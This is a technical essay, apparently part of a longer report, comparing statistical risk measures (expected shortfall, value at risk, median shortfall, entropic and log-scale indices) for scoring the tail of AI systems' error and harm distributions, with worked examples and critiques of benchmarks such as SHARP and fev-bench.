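In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four requirements for a measure of financial risk, and called a measure that meets all of them coherent. In terms of losses, the requirements are:

- Monotonicity: if one system's loss is no larger than another's in every case, its score is no larger either.
- Translation invariance: adding the same amount to every loss adds that amount to the score.
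- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
- Subadditivity: when two sets of losses are added together case by case, the combined score is no larger than the sum of the separate scores.

Expected shortfall and the other spectral measures meet all four conditions. Root mean square fails translation invariance. If every loss of System A rose by 1, its root mean square would rise by only 0.44, from 3.16 to 3.61.

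The entropic measure fails positive homogeneity, which would require the score to double when every loss doubles. This failure matters more in practice because the unit of severity is often arbitrary. At γ = 0.01, doubling every loss of System B multiplies its entropic score by almost 19, from 10.39 to about 194. An evaluator who changes the unit must therefore change γ to match, and cannot compare scores from tests that used the same γ on different severity scales.

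Value at risk is not subadditive, which means that the value for a whole system can exceed the sum of the values for its parts. Suppose that a product sends each of 1,000 requests through two AI components. The first causes a loss of 100 on eight requests, and the second causes a loss of 100 on eight others. Each component has 992 losses of 0, so its value at risk at 99% is 0. The product has 16 losses of 100 and 984 of 0, so its value at risk is 100. A developer who set a limit below 100 and checked only the components would pass both and ship a product that exceeds the limit. Expected shortfall at 99% is 80 for each component and 100 for the product, which is less than the sum of 160.

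He and colleagues think that subadditivity is overrated. They argue, among other things, that violations often depend on the level. In a well-known example, value at risk at 95% is higher for a diversified portfolio than for an undiversified one, but at 99% it is far lower, at 20,800 instead of 1,000,000. The violation in the example with two components also disappears at 99.5%, where the product and each of its components have a value at risk of 100. They also cite work showing that value at risk is subadditive far enough out in the tail for many realistic kinds of financial loss. This is only partly reassuring, because an evaluator has to pick a level without knowing whether it lies far enough out.

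They also argue that combining two businesses can create risk. They point out that if Barings Bank had run its Singapore unit as a separate company, the unit's collapse in 1995 would not have sunk the whole bank. But this argument relies on bankruptcy law, which caps what the owners of a failed subsidiary can lose. If the losses are injuries to users, splitting a product between two companies does not reduce them.

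Their strongest practical point is that the sum of two scores is often a poor upper limit on the combined score. The sum can be far too high, and if the separate scores are estimates that turn out too low, the true combined score can exceed it. An evaluator who can test the whole product should do that instead of adding up scores for its parts. Subadditivity is most useful when only the parts can be tested.

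### Elicitability

Value at risk has an advantage for judging forecasts. Suppose two analysts predict how bad the tail of a system's losses will be next month, and their employer wants to know whose method is better. Nobody knows the true distribution, so the employer has to score the predictions against the losses that occur.

A summary is elicitable if some scoring function of the forecast and the outcome has its lowest expected value when the forecast equals that summary. Squared error elicits the mean, and absolute error elicits the median. The pinball loss elicits other quantiles, including value at risk. At the 99% level, each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast adds 99 times as much to the score as each unit by which it falls short.

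No such function exists for expected shortfall. Suppose a System D has 999 losses of 0 and one of 100. Its expected shortfall at 99% is 10, the same as System A's. If a scoring function existed, 10 would be the best forecast for both A and D. It would then also be the best forecast for all 2,000 cases pooled together, because the pool's average score is the average of the two systems' average scores. But the 20 worst cases in the pool are one loss of 100 and 19 losses of 10, so the pool's expected shortfall is 14.5.

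The contradiction disappears if each forecast must include value at risk as well, since that is 10 for A and 0 for D. Once value at risk is known, expected shortfall can be written with an ordinary mean:

ES(α) = VaR(α) + (mean excess over VaR(α))/(1 − α)

The excess is the amount by which a loss exceeds value at risk, or zero if it does not. Means are elicitable, so a scoring function can reward the correct pair of value at risk and mean excess. Fissler and Ziegel proved this in 2016, according to He and colleagues, for distributions that have a finite mean and a unique quantile at the chosen level.

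A good joint score for value at risk and expected shortfall does not guarantee a good forecast of expected shortfall. He and colleagues give an example in which the true value at risk is 0.460 and the true expected shortfall is 0.838. One bank forecasts value at risk correctly but understates expected shortfall, while a benchmark model forecasts expected shortfall correctly but understates value at risk by the same proportion. Under one of the standard joint scoring functions, the bank scores better than the benchmark even if it understates expected shortfall by almost 45%. The function is designed to rank pairs of forecasts, so a regulator who cares only about expected shortfall would draw the wrong conclusion from this result.

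The entropic measure and root mean square are both elicitable and sensitive to the tail, because each takes the mean of transformed losses and converts it back to the original scale. Among coherent measures, only the expectiles are elicitable, according to He and colleagues. An expectile applies the idea of the pinball loss to squared errors. The 99% expectile is the forecast that minimises squared error when outcomes above it count 99 times as much as outcomes below. It is 9.2 for System A and 66.4 for System B, so it separates them, but it is harder to explain to a non-specialist than "the average of the worst 1%".

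Elicitability matters very little when an evaluator compares AI systems A and B on a finished test, because the evaluator has all the losses and can calculate expected shortfall directly, without scoring anyone's forecast. It becomes important when developers predict the tail of future losses in deployment and someone has to decide which prediction method to trust.

### The case for median shortfall

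He and colleagues recommend a different measure for bank regulation, the median of the tail instead of its mean. They call it median shortfall, and it turns out to be value at risk at a higher level:

MS(α) = VaR((1 + α)/2)

Median shortfall at 99% is therefore value at risk at 99.5%, which is 10 for A and 25 for B.

Median shortfall is elicitable because it is a quantile. It is also easy to check against later results. If a bank's forecasts of value at risk at 99.5% are right, the loss should exceed the forecast on about one day in 200, and an inspector only has to count those days. He et al. know of no equally direct test for expected shortfall.

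Median shortfall is also more robust to data errors than expected shortfall, which a single corrupted observation can change by any amount. If a grader mistyped one of System B's losses of 400 as 4,000, B's expected shortfall at 99% would jump from 100 to 460, while its median shortfall would stay at 25. He et al. argue that this stability is essential in regulation because banks use their own data and models, yet two banks with the same portfolio should hold about the same capital.

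But median shortfall would also stay at 25 if the 4,000 were correct. B's two losses of 400 do not affect it, because eight of the ten worst cases are losses of 25. It is even more misleading at the 95% level, where it equals value at risk at 97.5%, which is 10 for A and 0 for B.

He and colleagues reply that expected shortfall can miss extreme losses too. They construct a series of distributions in which one extreme loss grows while its probability shrinks, so that expected shortfall never changes. For example, if System B had one loss of 800 instead of two of 400, its expected shortfall at 99% would still be 100. Expected shortfall has this weakness because it is the mean of the losses in the tail and, like any other mean, depends only on their total.

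This reply shows less than they claim. Expected shortfall is the same for one loss of 800 as for two of 400, but it does rise when such large losses occur. If all ten of B's errors were losses of 25, its expected shortfall would be 25 instead of 100, while its median shortfall would still be 25. Median shortfall's insensitivity to large losses is a serious drawback in a safety test meant to detect rare disasters. A simpler protection against typing errors is to check the largest losses by hand, which on a test of 1,000 cases means checking ten.

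### Setting the sensitivity with a reference distribution

Choosing a level or a parameter indirectly sets how much rare losses count. In *Tailoring to the Tails*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2022) propose a more systematic method, in which the designer chooses a reference distribution whose tail has the desired behaviour and then uses a risk measure whose sensitivity matches it.

A coherent upper probability links the risk measure to its reference distribution. It assigns each event the highest probability that the risk measure allows. For expected shortfall at 99%, this is 100 times the event's observed frequency, capped at 1. System B has a loss of 400 in 0.2% of cases, which expected shortfall raises to 20% and the average worst loss in ten uses raises to about 2%. Each reference distribution corresponds to exactly one upper probability, so choosing the distribution determines how much to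 inflate the probabilities of events of every frequency, not only those beyond one cutoff.

Their main example is measures that allow for unrepresentative test cases. The evaluator considers every distribution within a certain distance of the one observed on the test and reports the highest mean loss among them. One common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. With a limit of 0.1, the highest mean is 2.6 for System A and 18.5 for System B. B's is higher because the mean rises a great deal when its losses of 400 become slightly more frequent.

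Fröhlich and Williamson show that measures based on this divergence are closely tied to "subexponential" losses, meaning here losses whose tail shrinks at least as fast as an exponential curve. The entropic measure helps explain the connection because it averages e^(γ × loss), and this average is infinite if very large losses become rare more slowly than e^(γ × loss) grows. On a finite test the result is always finite, but with such a heavy tail it depends mostly on the largest loss that happened to occur and tends to grow as the test gets longer. A less sensitive measure would suit such losses better.

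The designer still has to judge which reference distribution is right, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. But it may be easier to discuss what kind of tail would be tolerable than to defend a value of γ.

### SHARP and the tails of language models

Abhishek and colleagues used several of these measures in SHARP, their comparison of 11 language models on 901 prompts. The main score is expected shortfall at 95%, but earlier steps in the calculation also give extra weight to high values.

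For each of the four dimensions of harm, such as bias, Abhishek and colleagues took the root mean square of most of each judge model's ratings to get a value between 0 and 1. They then merged the three judges' values with an entropic measure whose parameter is 5. If two judges' values for a response are 0 and the third's is 1, the merged value is 0.78, while the mean is 0.33.

The next step combines the four dimensions, h₁ to h₄, into one harm score:

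H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

H is 0.5 if one dimension is 0.5 and the others are 0, and 0.94 if all four are 0.5. The formula comes from reliability engineering, where it gives the probability that at least one of several independent parts fails. The four dimensions are far from independent. Their average correlation is between 0.64 and 0.89, depending on the model, so one bad sentence may count several times.

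Abhishek and colleagues reply that the correlations are much lower among the worst 5% of responses, between 0.01 and 0.48. This is weak support because they selected those responses by their combined score, and selecting for a high total tends to lower the correlation between its parts. A response can qualify with one very high value and three moderate ones.

Finally, they convert H to a "log-risk":

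L = −log(1 − H + 0.000001)

| Harm score H | Log-risk L |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 |

SHARP takes the logarithm of the remaining safety, 1 − H, which approaches zero as harm increases, so the log-risk rises fastest at the top of the scale. A rise in H from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.30 to the log-risk, while an equal rise from 0 to 0.09 adds only 0.09. Taking the logarithm of a loss itself would instead compress the largest values.

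Stretching the scale separates models whose H values are bunched near the maximum. For ten of the 11 models, the mean H over the worst 5% of prompts lies between 0.96 and 1.00. On the log-risk scale, the same models range from 3.5 to 8.4.

The drawback of the extra spread is that the largest values depend on the small constant in the formula. A response with the maximum rating on a single dimension has a log-risk of at least 13.8, but that minimum would be 6.9 if the constant were 0.001. Abhishek and colleagues also describe H and L as meaningful only in their order, yet a mean over the worst 5% of prompts requires the distances between values to be meaningful too. The order of the models is more stable than the distances. Ranking them by the mean of H over the worst 5% instead of the mean of L swaps only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, which are nearly equal on both.

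Abhishek and colleagues present GPT-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as a "decision flip" to show what the average hides, but GPT-oss-120b ranks seventh and DeepSeek-Chat eighth on both mean log-risk and expected shortfall. Their mean log-risks are 1.209 and 1.296, which Abhishek and colleagues call nearly identical, and their expected shortfalls are 5.286 and 5.735, a gap of about 0.45. The gap in expected shortfall looks larger mainly because the numbers are larger, as DeepSeek-Chat's mean is 7% higher and its expected shortfall 8% higher. The 95% interval for the gap in expected shortfall runs from −0.23 to 1.25, so sampling error alone could explain it.

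Simpler scores produced almost the same ranking of the 11 models. Abhishek and colleagues compared expected shortfall of the log-risk with the plain mean of H, which uses neither a logarithm nor a tail, and found a rank correlation of 0.98. Two other tail scores, one based on the overall size of the four harm values and the other on the largest of them, had correlations of 0.97 and 0.95. Changing the level from 95% to 90% or 97.5% also made little difference, with a correlation of 0.99 for both.

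Abhishek and colleagues suggest using expected shortfall to exclude models above a limit instead of ranking them. In their data, this would also make little difference, because a limit of 4 on expected shortfall admits the same five models as a limit of 0.6 on the mean log-risk.

The agreement arises partly because the models differ in their general level of harm, so those with worse tails also do worse on ordinary prompts. It also arises because the stretched scale makes the mean sensitive to the tail. The worst 5% of prompts account for about a fifth of the mean log-risk of the two Llama models and just over half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. If an evaluator assigns large enough losses to severe errors, the plain mean of the losses will already be partly tail-sensitive.

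## Turning a skewed error distribution into a symmetric index

An evaluator who wants a symmetric score would normally take the logarithm of the loss itself, which SHARP does not do. The logarithm brings the largest losses closer to the rest, and the new scale is easier to read and suits standard statistics better. But an average on that scale makes System B, with its two losses of 400, look much safer than System A.

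### The usual transformations

A symmetrising transformation replaces each loss x with g(x), where g is increasing, so worse outcomes still have higher values. In the table, log is the natural logarithm, p is a rate, and r is the rank of a loss among n losses, counting from 1 for the smallest.

| Transformation | Formula | Works for |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | log x | Losses above zero |
| Box–Cox | (x^λ − 1)/λ, or log x when λ = 0 | Losses above zero |
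| Yeo–Johnson | For x ≥ 0, the Box–Cox formula applied to 1 + x; for x < 0, −((1 − x)^(2 − λ) − 1)/(2 − λ) | Any number, including signed errors |
| Log-odds | log(p/(1 − p)) | Rates strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Normal score | Φ⁻¹((r − 0.5)/n) | Anything with an order |

Using the logarithm means assuming that the ratios between losses matter. Every doubling of a loss adds 0.69 to its natural logarithm, whether from 1 to 2 or from 200 to 400. The logarithm makes a distribution exactly symmetric only if the losses spread out by equal factors above and below their median.

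The Box–Cox parameter λ sets the strength of the correction. At λ = 1 the shape of the distribution is unchanged, at λ = 0.5 the function is a rescaled and shifted square root, and at λ = 0 it is the logarithm. Statisticians usually choose the λ that brings the data closest to a normal distribution. For losses with a long upper tail, that λ is typically below 1, so the fitted function compresses the largest losses.

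The Yeo–Johnson transformation extends the idea to zero and negative numbers. Losses are never negative, so they need only the half of the formula for non-negative values, and λ = 0 gives log(1 + loss), a common choice when some losses are zero. For signed errors, the formula compresses values on one side of zero and stretches those on the other. At λ = 0, an error of +9 becomes 2.3 and an error of −9 becomes −49.5. A transformation that makes a distribution more symmetric can therefore weight equal misses very unequally.

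Log-odds apply to rates. On this scale, a fall in the violation rate from 2% to 1% is almost the same size as a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, and rates of 10% and 90% are equally far from 50%. The odds of an error are 1 to 9 for System A and 1 to 99 for System B, so A's odds are 11 times B's. Log-odds are undefined at 0% and do not account for severity.

Normal scores require the fewest assumptions because they use only the order of the losses. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the cases into the matching point on a standard bell curve. The worst of 1,000 losses, if untied, scores 3.29 whether it is 400 or 40,000, so the score does not reflect the size of the worst error.

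An evaluator also has to rank all the systems' losses together, since separate rankings would give every system without ties the same set of scores. When A and B are ranked jointly and tied losses share their average rank, the mean normal score is 0.13 for A and −0.04 for B. Neither mean changes if B's two worst losses grow a hundredfold. Joint ranking also makes each score depend on which other systems took part. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a test of forecasting models, warns that a score based only on the order of the models on each task doesn't reflect magnitudes and depends on which models are included.

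### Steadier variance

Raw errors tend to grow with the size of the quantity a system predicts, so errors on the largest quantities dominate an average. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) examined this problem using seven models that had forecast both COVID-19 cases and deaths for 32 European locations between March 2021 and December 2022.

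The right transformation depends on how the spread of the outcomes grows with their mean. A logarithm makes the spread roughly constant if the standard deviation is proportional to the mean, and a square root does so if the variance is. Bosse and colleagues found that the typical penalty grew in proportion to the median forecast raised to a power between 0.83 and 0.89, where a power of 1 corresponds to the logarithm and 0.5 to the square root. The penalties for forecasts of about 10 and about 100,000 cases differed by a factor of around two after a logarithm, compared with more than ten after a square root.

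Taking logarithms changed how the models ranked on average, although the hub's combined forecast stayed first. Models that missed the start of a wave scored worse than before, and models that predicted further growth after a peak were penalized less. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the forecasts are for. A hospital planning its beds may care more about the peak, where the absolute errors are largest.

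Before the comparison, Bosse and colleagues also removed wildly wrong forecasts, fewer than 0.2% of each model's total, because these had too much influence on the averages. They wanted to show the effect of the logarithm in a well-behaved setting, and they say that a regular evaluation should usually keep such forecasts. Their results therefore describe what a logarithm does to ordinary errors, not to the extreme errors that a tail-sensitive score is meant to capture.

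### Why the average then favours System B

The logarithm and the square root are concave, so each additional unit of loss adds less to the transformed value than the one before. A loss of 400 is 40 times a loss of 10, but log(401) is only 2.5 times log(11). The table below gives the mean of several functions of the loss.

| Mean of | System A | System B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(1 + loss) | 0.240 | 0.038 | B, by a factor of 6.3 |
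| √loss | 0.316 | 0.080 | B, by a factor of 4.0 |
| Loss | 1.0 | 1.0 | Neither |
| Loss² | 10 | 325 | A, by a factor of 32.5 |

On the original scale, B's errors are ten times rarer than A's but on average ten times larger, so the two systems tie. A concave function shrinks the difference in size but not the difference in frequency, so B scores better.

No other concave function would avoid this problem. B has the same mean as A and an expected shortfall at least as high at every level. For any such pair, the mean of a concave function is never higher for the system with the heavier tail. The choice of function only determines the size of that system's undeserved advantage.

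The zeros in the example are not the cause either. Suppose the errors of two systems follow lognormal distributions, so the logarithms of the errors are normally distributed. Both systems have a mean error of 1, but the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.5 for one and 2 for the other.

| | Spread 0.5 | Spread 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Mean of log(loss) | −0.125 | −2 |
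| Value at risk, 99% | 2.8 | 14.2 |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | 3.4 | 37 |

On the log scale, these data are well suited to a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance. With 1,000 cases from each system, the system with the wider spread is expected to have the lower mean log error, by about 29 standard errors. The test is valid, and it correctly shows that this system's typical error is smaller. But the system's expected shortfall is 11 times as high as the other's, so a reader who used the result to judge safety would pick the wrong system with great confidence.

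### Tighter worst-case bounds

Symmetry also limits how far the upper tail can extend when an evaluator knows only the mean and standard deviation of a distribution. In general, the 99% quantile can lie up to 9.95 standard deviations above the mean. In that extreme case, 1% of the values lie at that distance and the other 99% lie slightly below the mean. If the distribution is symmetric, every high value has a matching low value that also adds to the variance, so the limit falls to 7.07 standard deviations. The extreme case then has 1% of the values at that distance above the mean, 1% at the same distance below it, and the rest at the mean.

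Liu, Zhang and Zuo (2026), in *Robust distortion riskmetrics under symmetry, unimodality, and Wasserstein constraints*, give the symmetric bound at a level α above one half:

VaR(α) ≤ mean + (standard deviation)/√(2(1 − α))

The same limit holds for expected shortfall. Without symmetry, the last term becomes √(α/(1 − α)) standard deviations. Liu and colleagues credit the closed-form bounds for the general case to 2003 work by Ghaoui and colleagues.

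An evaluator who wrongly assumes a symmetric distribution can set the upper limit on expected shortfall too low. System B's standard deviation is 18, so the symmetric formula gives a limit of 286 at the 99.8% level. B's actual expected shortfall, the average of its two worst losses, is 400, just under the general formula's limit of 403.

A transformation can make the symmetry assumption true without making the bound more useful. For the lognormal distribution with spread 2, the logarithms are symmetric with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 2. The symmetric bound on their 99% quantile is −2 + 7.07 × 2, or 12.1, which corresponds to a loss of about 188,000. The general bound on the untransformed losses is 74, and the true quantile is 14.2. With a spread of 0.5, the bound is 30 using logarithms and 6.3 using the untransformed losses, and the true quantile is 2.8. In both cases, converting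 back to losses more than cancels the gain from symmetry.

### A pile of zeros

None of these functions can make the losses of A or B symmetric, because most of those losses are zero. A function g maps all 990 of B's zeros to g(0), which is the median because more than half of the cases are there. If g is increasing, the other ten cases are above the median and none are below it. Even if fewer than half of the losses were zero, the transformed losses could be symmetric only if equally many were tied at the highest value.

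System A has only two distinct losses, so applying any increasing function to them leaves its skewness at 2.7. For System B, log(1 + loss) lowers the skewness from 21.8 to 11.3. Giving every error the same value would discard severity and still leave the skewness at 9.8.

The 1 in log(1 + loss) avoids the logarithm of zero but can make results depend on the unit in which loss is measured. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, studied functions of this kind in economics, where researchers use them for outcomes that are sometimes zero, such as earnings. They proved that if a treatment changes the share of zeros, a researcher can make its average effect on the transformed outcome any size by changing the outcome's unit.

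The same thing happens to A and B. If the losses are in dollars, someone could just as well record them in cents or hundreds of dollars.

| Unit | Mean of log(1 + loss), A | Mean of log(1 + loss), B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of dollars | 0.0095 | 0.0050 | 1.9 |
| Dollars | 0.240 | 0.038 | 6.3 |
| Cents | 0.691 | 0.084 | 8.2 |

According to Chen and Roth, multiplying the outcome by a factor changes the gap by roughly the logarithm of that factor times the difference in the share of non-zero cases. Switching from dollars to cents should therefore widen the gap by log(100) × 0.09, or 0.41, which matches the actual increase. As the units get smaller, the ratio approaches 10, which is the ratio of the two error rates, and severity stops mattering.

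The problem is common. Chen and Roth recalculated results from *American Economic Review* papers that had used a similar function. In half of the papers, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimate by more than its original size. Replacing the 1 in log(1 + x) with another constant doesn't help, because it has the same effect as changing the unit.

Bosse and colleagues treat the constant as an explicit choice and suggest plotting how much weight small and large targets receive under several constants. As a rule of thumb, the constant barely matters for values more than 50 times its size. With a very large constant, the function is almost a straight line, so the ranking matches that of the untransformed scores.

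One remedy Chen and Roth list is to model whether an outcome occurs separately from how large it is, which for AI errors means modelling frequency and severity separately. System A fails in 10% of cases with a mean severity of 10, and B fails in 1% with a mean severity of 100. The zeros, which are cases without an error, now affect only the frequency, so taking the logarithm of the severities requires no added constant. The logged severities may still be asymmetric, since eight of B's ten errors have a severity of 25 and two have a severity of 400.

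*R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, splits the loss further into three factors:

Expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × (mean severity, given harm)

The extra factor is useful because people or other safeguards catch some failures before they do damage. However, the product is again a mean, and it is 1.0 for both A and B if every error causes harm. To measure the tail, an evaluator has to keep the whole distribution of severities. *R-BED* warns that the formula is not a validated forecasting model and that users must disclose heavy tails.

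A model with separate parts also needs a check that each part does what its designer intended. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) describes an AI forecaster whose errors usually follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 and occasionally follow a lognormal distribution. The lognormal part is meant to supply rare large errors, but with the chosen parameters it is milder than the bell curve. Its mean is 3.74 and its 99% quantile is about 17, while the ordinary errors exceed 25 in size about 1% of the time.

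### An index that keeps the tail

The average did most of the damage in the comparison of A and B, so an evaluator could keep the transformation and replace the average with a tail summary. Such an index takes four steps:

1. Replace each loss with log(1 + loss).
2. Take expected shortfall at 99% of the new values.
3. Subtract the result for a reference system.
4. For readers who want losses, convert the result of step 2 back by taking its exponential and subtracting 1.

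Step 2 gives 2.40 for System A and 3.81 for System B, so B now looks worse. B's index is +1.41 relative to A, and A's is −1.41 relative to B. An index of zero means that a system's tail equals the reference's. Changing the reference shifts every system's index by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Comparisons over time need a fixed reference, because an index centred on a moving one, such as AILuminate's, could rise for a system that had not changed.

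Step 4 returns 10 for A, which is its true expected shortfall. For B it returns 43.9 instead of 100.

#### What survives the conversion

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that, for any finite set of numbers and any function that never decreases, the quantile of the transformed data is the transformed quantile. Such a function keeps the losses in order, so the 995th smallest stays the 995th smallest. For example, B's value at risk at 99.5% is 25, which becomes log(26) on the new scale and converts back to exactly 25.

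*Quantiles Equivariance* (Hosseini, 2010) gives a counterexample to the rule for distributions in general, but shows that the rule holds if the increasing function is left-continuous, as the logarithm is. The paper also shows that the rule fails for a median that averages two middle values. For losses of 1 and 100, that median is 50.5, but the median of their logarithms converts back to 10. Software that interpolates between neighbouring losses can cause the same discrepancy.

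For every such change of scale, the quantile of the transformed losses equals the transformed quantile of the original losses, and this property comes close to defining quantiles. *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026) calls it ordinal covariance and cites work by Chambers and by Fadina and colleagues that characterises quantiles by it. Means and expected shortfall lack the property because they depend on the distances between losses, which the transformation changes. B's mean loss is 1, for example, but the mean of its logarithms, 0.038, converts back to a loss of 0.039.

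B's converted figure of 43.9 is a kind of geometric mean of its ten worst losses. The logarithm still shrinks the two losses of 400 before they are averaged with the eight losses of 25. Replacing the ordinary mean with expected shortfall confines this discount to the worst 1% of losses but does not remove it.

#### Taking the logarithm last

The alternative is to calculate expected shortfall from the original losses and take a logarithm only at the end:

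Index = log(ES of the system / ES of the reference)

For B with A as the reference, the index is the natural logarithm of 100/10, or 2.30. In base 2 it is 3.3, so B's tail is 3.3 doublings worse than A's. Swapping the two systems reverses the sign, and the index doesn't depend on the unit or need an added constant. Converting back is exact because there is only one number to convert.

The next table compares the two orders of operation and adds System E, which has one loss of 1,000 and 999 losses of 0. Its mean is 1.0, like the other systems'.

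| | Expected shortfall, 99% | Logarithm first, converted back |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 10 |
| System B | 100 | 43.9 |
| B, if its losses of 400 were 40,000 | 8,020 | 112 |
| System E | 100 | 1.0 |

When B's two worst losses grow a hundredfold, its expected shortfall grows eightyfold, but the figure that takes the logarithm first grows only about two and a half times. The problem is more serious for system E, whose expected shortfall is ten times A's, because the index that takes the logarithm first makes its tail look ten times milder than A's. Nine of E's ten worst cases are zeros, and the logarithm reduces the remaining loss to 6.9 before it is averaged with them. The four-step index can therefore repeat the original mistake whenever failures are rarer than the chosen level.

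For a finished test, the logarithm should be taken last, after the expected shortfall is computed. This order doesn't make the distribution of losses symmetric, so it doesn't provide the steadier variance or the simple t-test. It does provide a symmetric scale for comparing systems, and it preserves their ranking by expected shortfall. The comparison is undefined if either system's worst 1% of cases contains no loss. An evaluator would then have to report that result in words or use a more extreme level.

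Taking the logarithm first makes sense if each tenfold increase in the recorded loss adds the same amount of harm. But then the logarithms are the true losses, and the evaluator should have recorded them from the start.

For forecasts, Bosse and colleagues recommend transforming both the forecast and the outcome before scoring. If an evaluator instead takes the logarithm of each score, forecasters may do better by reporting something other than what they believe. In their simulation, overconfident models scored best under that procedure. Taking the logarithm of only the final average doesn't create this incentive, because it cannot change which forecaster has the lower average.

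### Training an AI assessor on compressed errors

Some systems that predict errors also use compression followed by conversion. An AI assessor is a separate model that estimates how badly another system will do on a given case before that system runs. An assessor meant to predict squared errors can be trained on squared errors directly, or it can be trained on a different measure and its predictions converted. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, tested whether the second method works better.

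They used ten datasets with numerical targets, on subjects such as house prices and the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and trained up to 255 versions of tree-based models on each. Assessors then learned to predict the absolute, squared or logistic errors of those models. The logistic error is

2/(1 + 3^(−k)) − 1

where k is the size of the error divided by the mean size. An average error scores 0.5, an error twice as large 0.8, and one three times as large 0.93. No error can score more than 1.

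For each dataset, the indirect route earned a point if it was significantly better than direct training and lost a point if it was significantly worse. Training on logistic errors scored a net +3 out of 10 when the target was the absolute error and +8 when it was the squared error. These scores are for one popular type of assessor, but other types gave similar patterns. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that the improvements were smaller than one would expect from the scores.

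Their explanation is that the very largest errors are mostly due to chance. Training an assessor on squared errors gives much of the weight to a few cases that it cannot predict, and a bounded measure reduces their influence.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues judged the assessors only by rank correlation, so their result doesn't show that compression preserves information about the tail. An error has the same rank whether it is absolute, squared or logistic, and converting the predictions at the end doesn't change their order. The comparison therefore couldn't detect a converted prediction that was far too low.

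Suppose one type of case has a 1% chance of an error 40 times the mean size and otherwise no error. The expected error is 0.4 times the mean size. An assessor that correctly predicts the average logistic error would predict 0.01, which converts back to 0.018 times the mean size, about 1/22 of the expected error. Such an assessor might be useful for deciding which cases to check first but greatly underestimate how much damage to expect.

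In a second experiment in the same study, by contrast, the best measure to train on was the logarithm of the probability that a model had assigned to the correct class. Across ten classification datasets, it beat direct training on 8 for one standard target and on 9 for another. A logarithm stretches the scale near zero, so here it emphasised the worst errors, where that probability was lowest. When the worst errors have the largest values, a logarithm compresses them instead.

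### Symmetric indices in published evaluations

Forecasting benchmarks already use a log scale centred on a reference system. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasting models on 100 tasks, from energy demand to retail sales. It divides a model's error on each task by that of a simple baseline, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. It then averages the logarithms of these ratios, so that halving the baseline's error on one task cancels doubling it on another. The choice of baseline also normally doesn't affect the ranking of the models.

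The score is a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the error ratios, and this makes it insensitive to rare disasters. Suppose a model halves the baseline's error on 99 tasks and has 100 times its error on the last. The ordinary mean of the ratios is 1.5, so the model looks 50% worse than the baseline. The geometric mean is 0.53, so it looks 47% better. Shchur and colleagues also cap all ratios at 100 to limit the influence of extreme values, so a ratio of 10,000 on the last task would give the same result. When a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, they substitute the baseline's error, so a complete failure counts as matching the baseline.

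The published score is also less symmetric than the average logarithm it is computed from. Shchur and colleagues convert that average back to an error ratio and subtract it from 1, so a model with half the baseline's error scores 0.5 and one with twice the baseline's error scores −1. If they had reported the average logarithm itself, the two models would be equally far from zero.

The official scoring of two other forecasting benchmarks, GIFT-Eval and TIME, also divides errors by those of a seasonal baseline and takes a geometric mean, according to *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026). BOOM, a benchmark of data from monitoring computer systems, contains flat series on which a model can have zero error. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so *This Time is Different* (2025) adds a constant before averaging and subtracts it afterwards. It puts series on which the baseline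 is perfect in a separate group and takes their ordinary average, which is in effect the split that Chen and Roth recommend for zeros.

Weather researchers, by contrast, have a symmetric index meant for extremes. Ferro and Stephenson introduced the Symmetric Extremal Dependence Index, or SEDI, in 2011. It uses the hit rate H, the share of extreme events that a system predicted, and the false alarm rate F, the share of other occasions on which it wrongly predicted one:

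SEDI = (log-odds of F − log-odds of H)/(log F + log H + log(1 − F) + log(1 − H))

On the symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI), a perfect system scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. Swapping the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F reverses the sign. *FuXi-Extreme* (2023), a study of an AI weather model, adopted SEDI because a more common score tends towards zero as events become rarer, however good the forecasts are. In *PARDIG* (2026), an AI system that estimates rainfall from satellite data kept SEDI values above roughly 0.55 to 0.8 at thresholds up to 25 millimetres an hour.

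SEDI comes closer to a symmetric tail index than the forecasting benchmarks do, but it only counts events, so it measures how well a system detects extremes but not how large its errors are. At a threshold of 25 millimetres, for example, missing a 26-millimetre storm lowers the score as much as missing a 100-millimetre one.

The comparison can also change further into the tail. *Beyond the record* (2026) scores AI forecasts of record heat, cold and wind relative to a conventional forecast, raising the threshold in steps beyond the old record. For heat, the AI systems beat the conventional forecast at every threshold when ERA5, a standard reconstruction of past weather, served as the truth. For wind, some lost their advantage at the most extreme thresholds. With a different dataset as the truth, two systems did worse than the conventional forecast near the heat record and better well beyond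 it. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) attributes the field's conflicting findings to such choices of data, metric and definition of an extreme. An index centred on a reference should therefore be reported with its threshold and source of truth.

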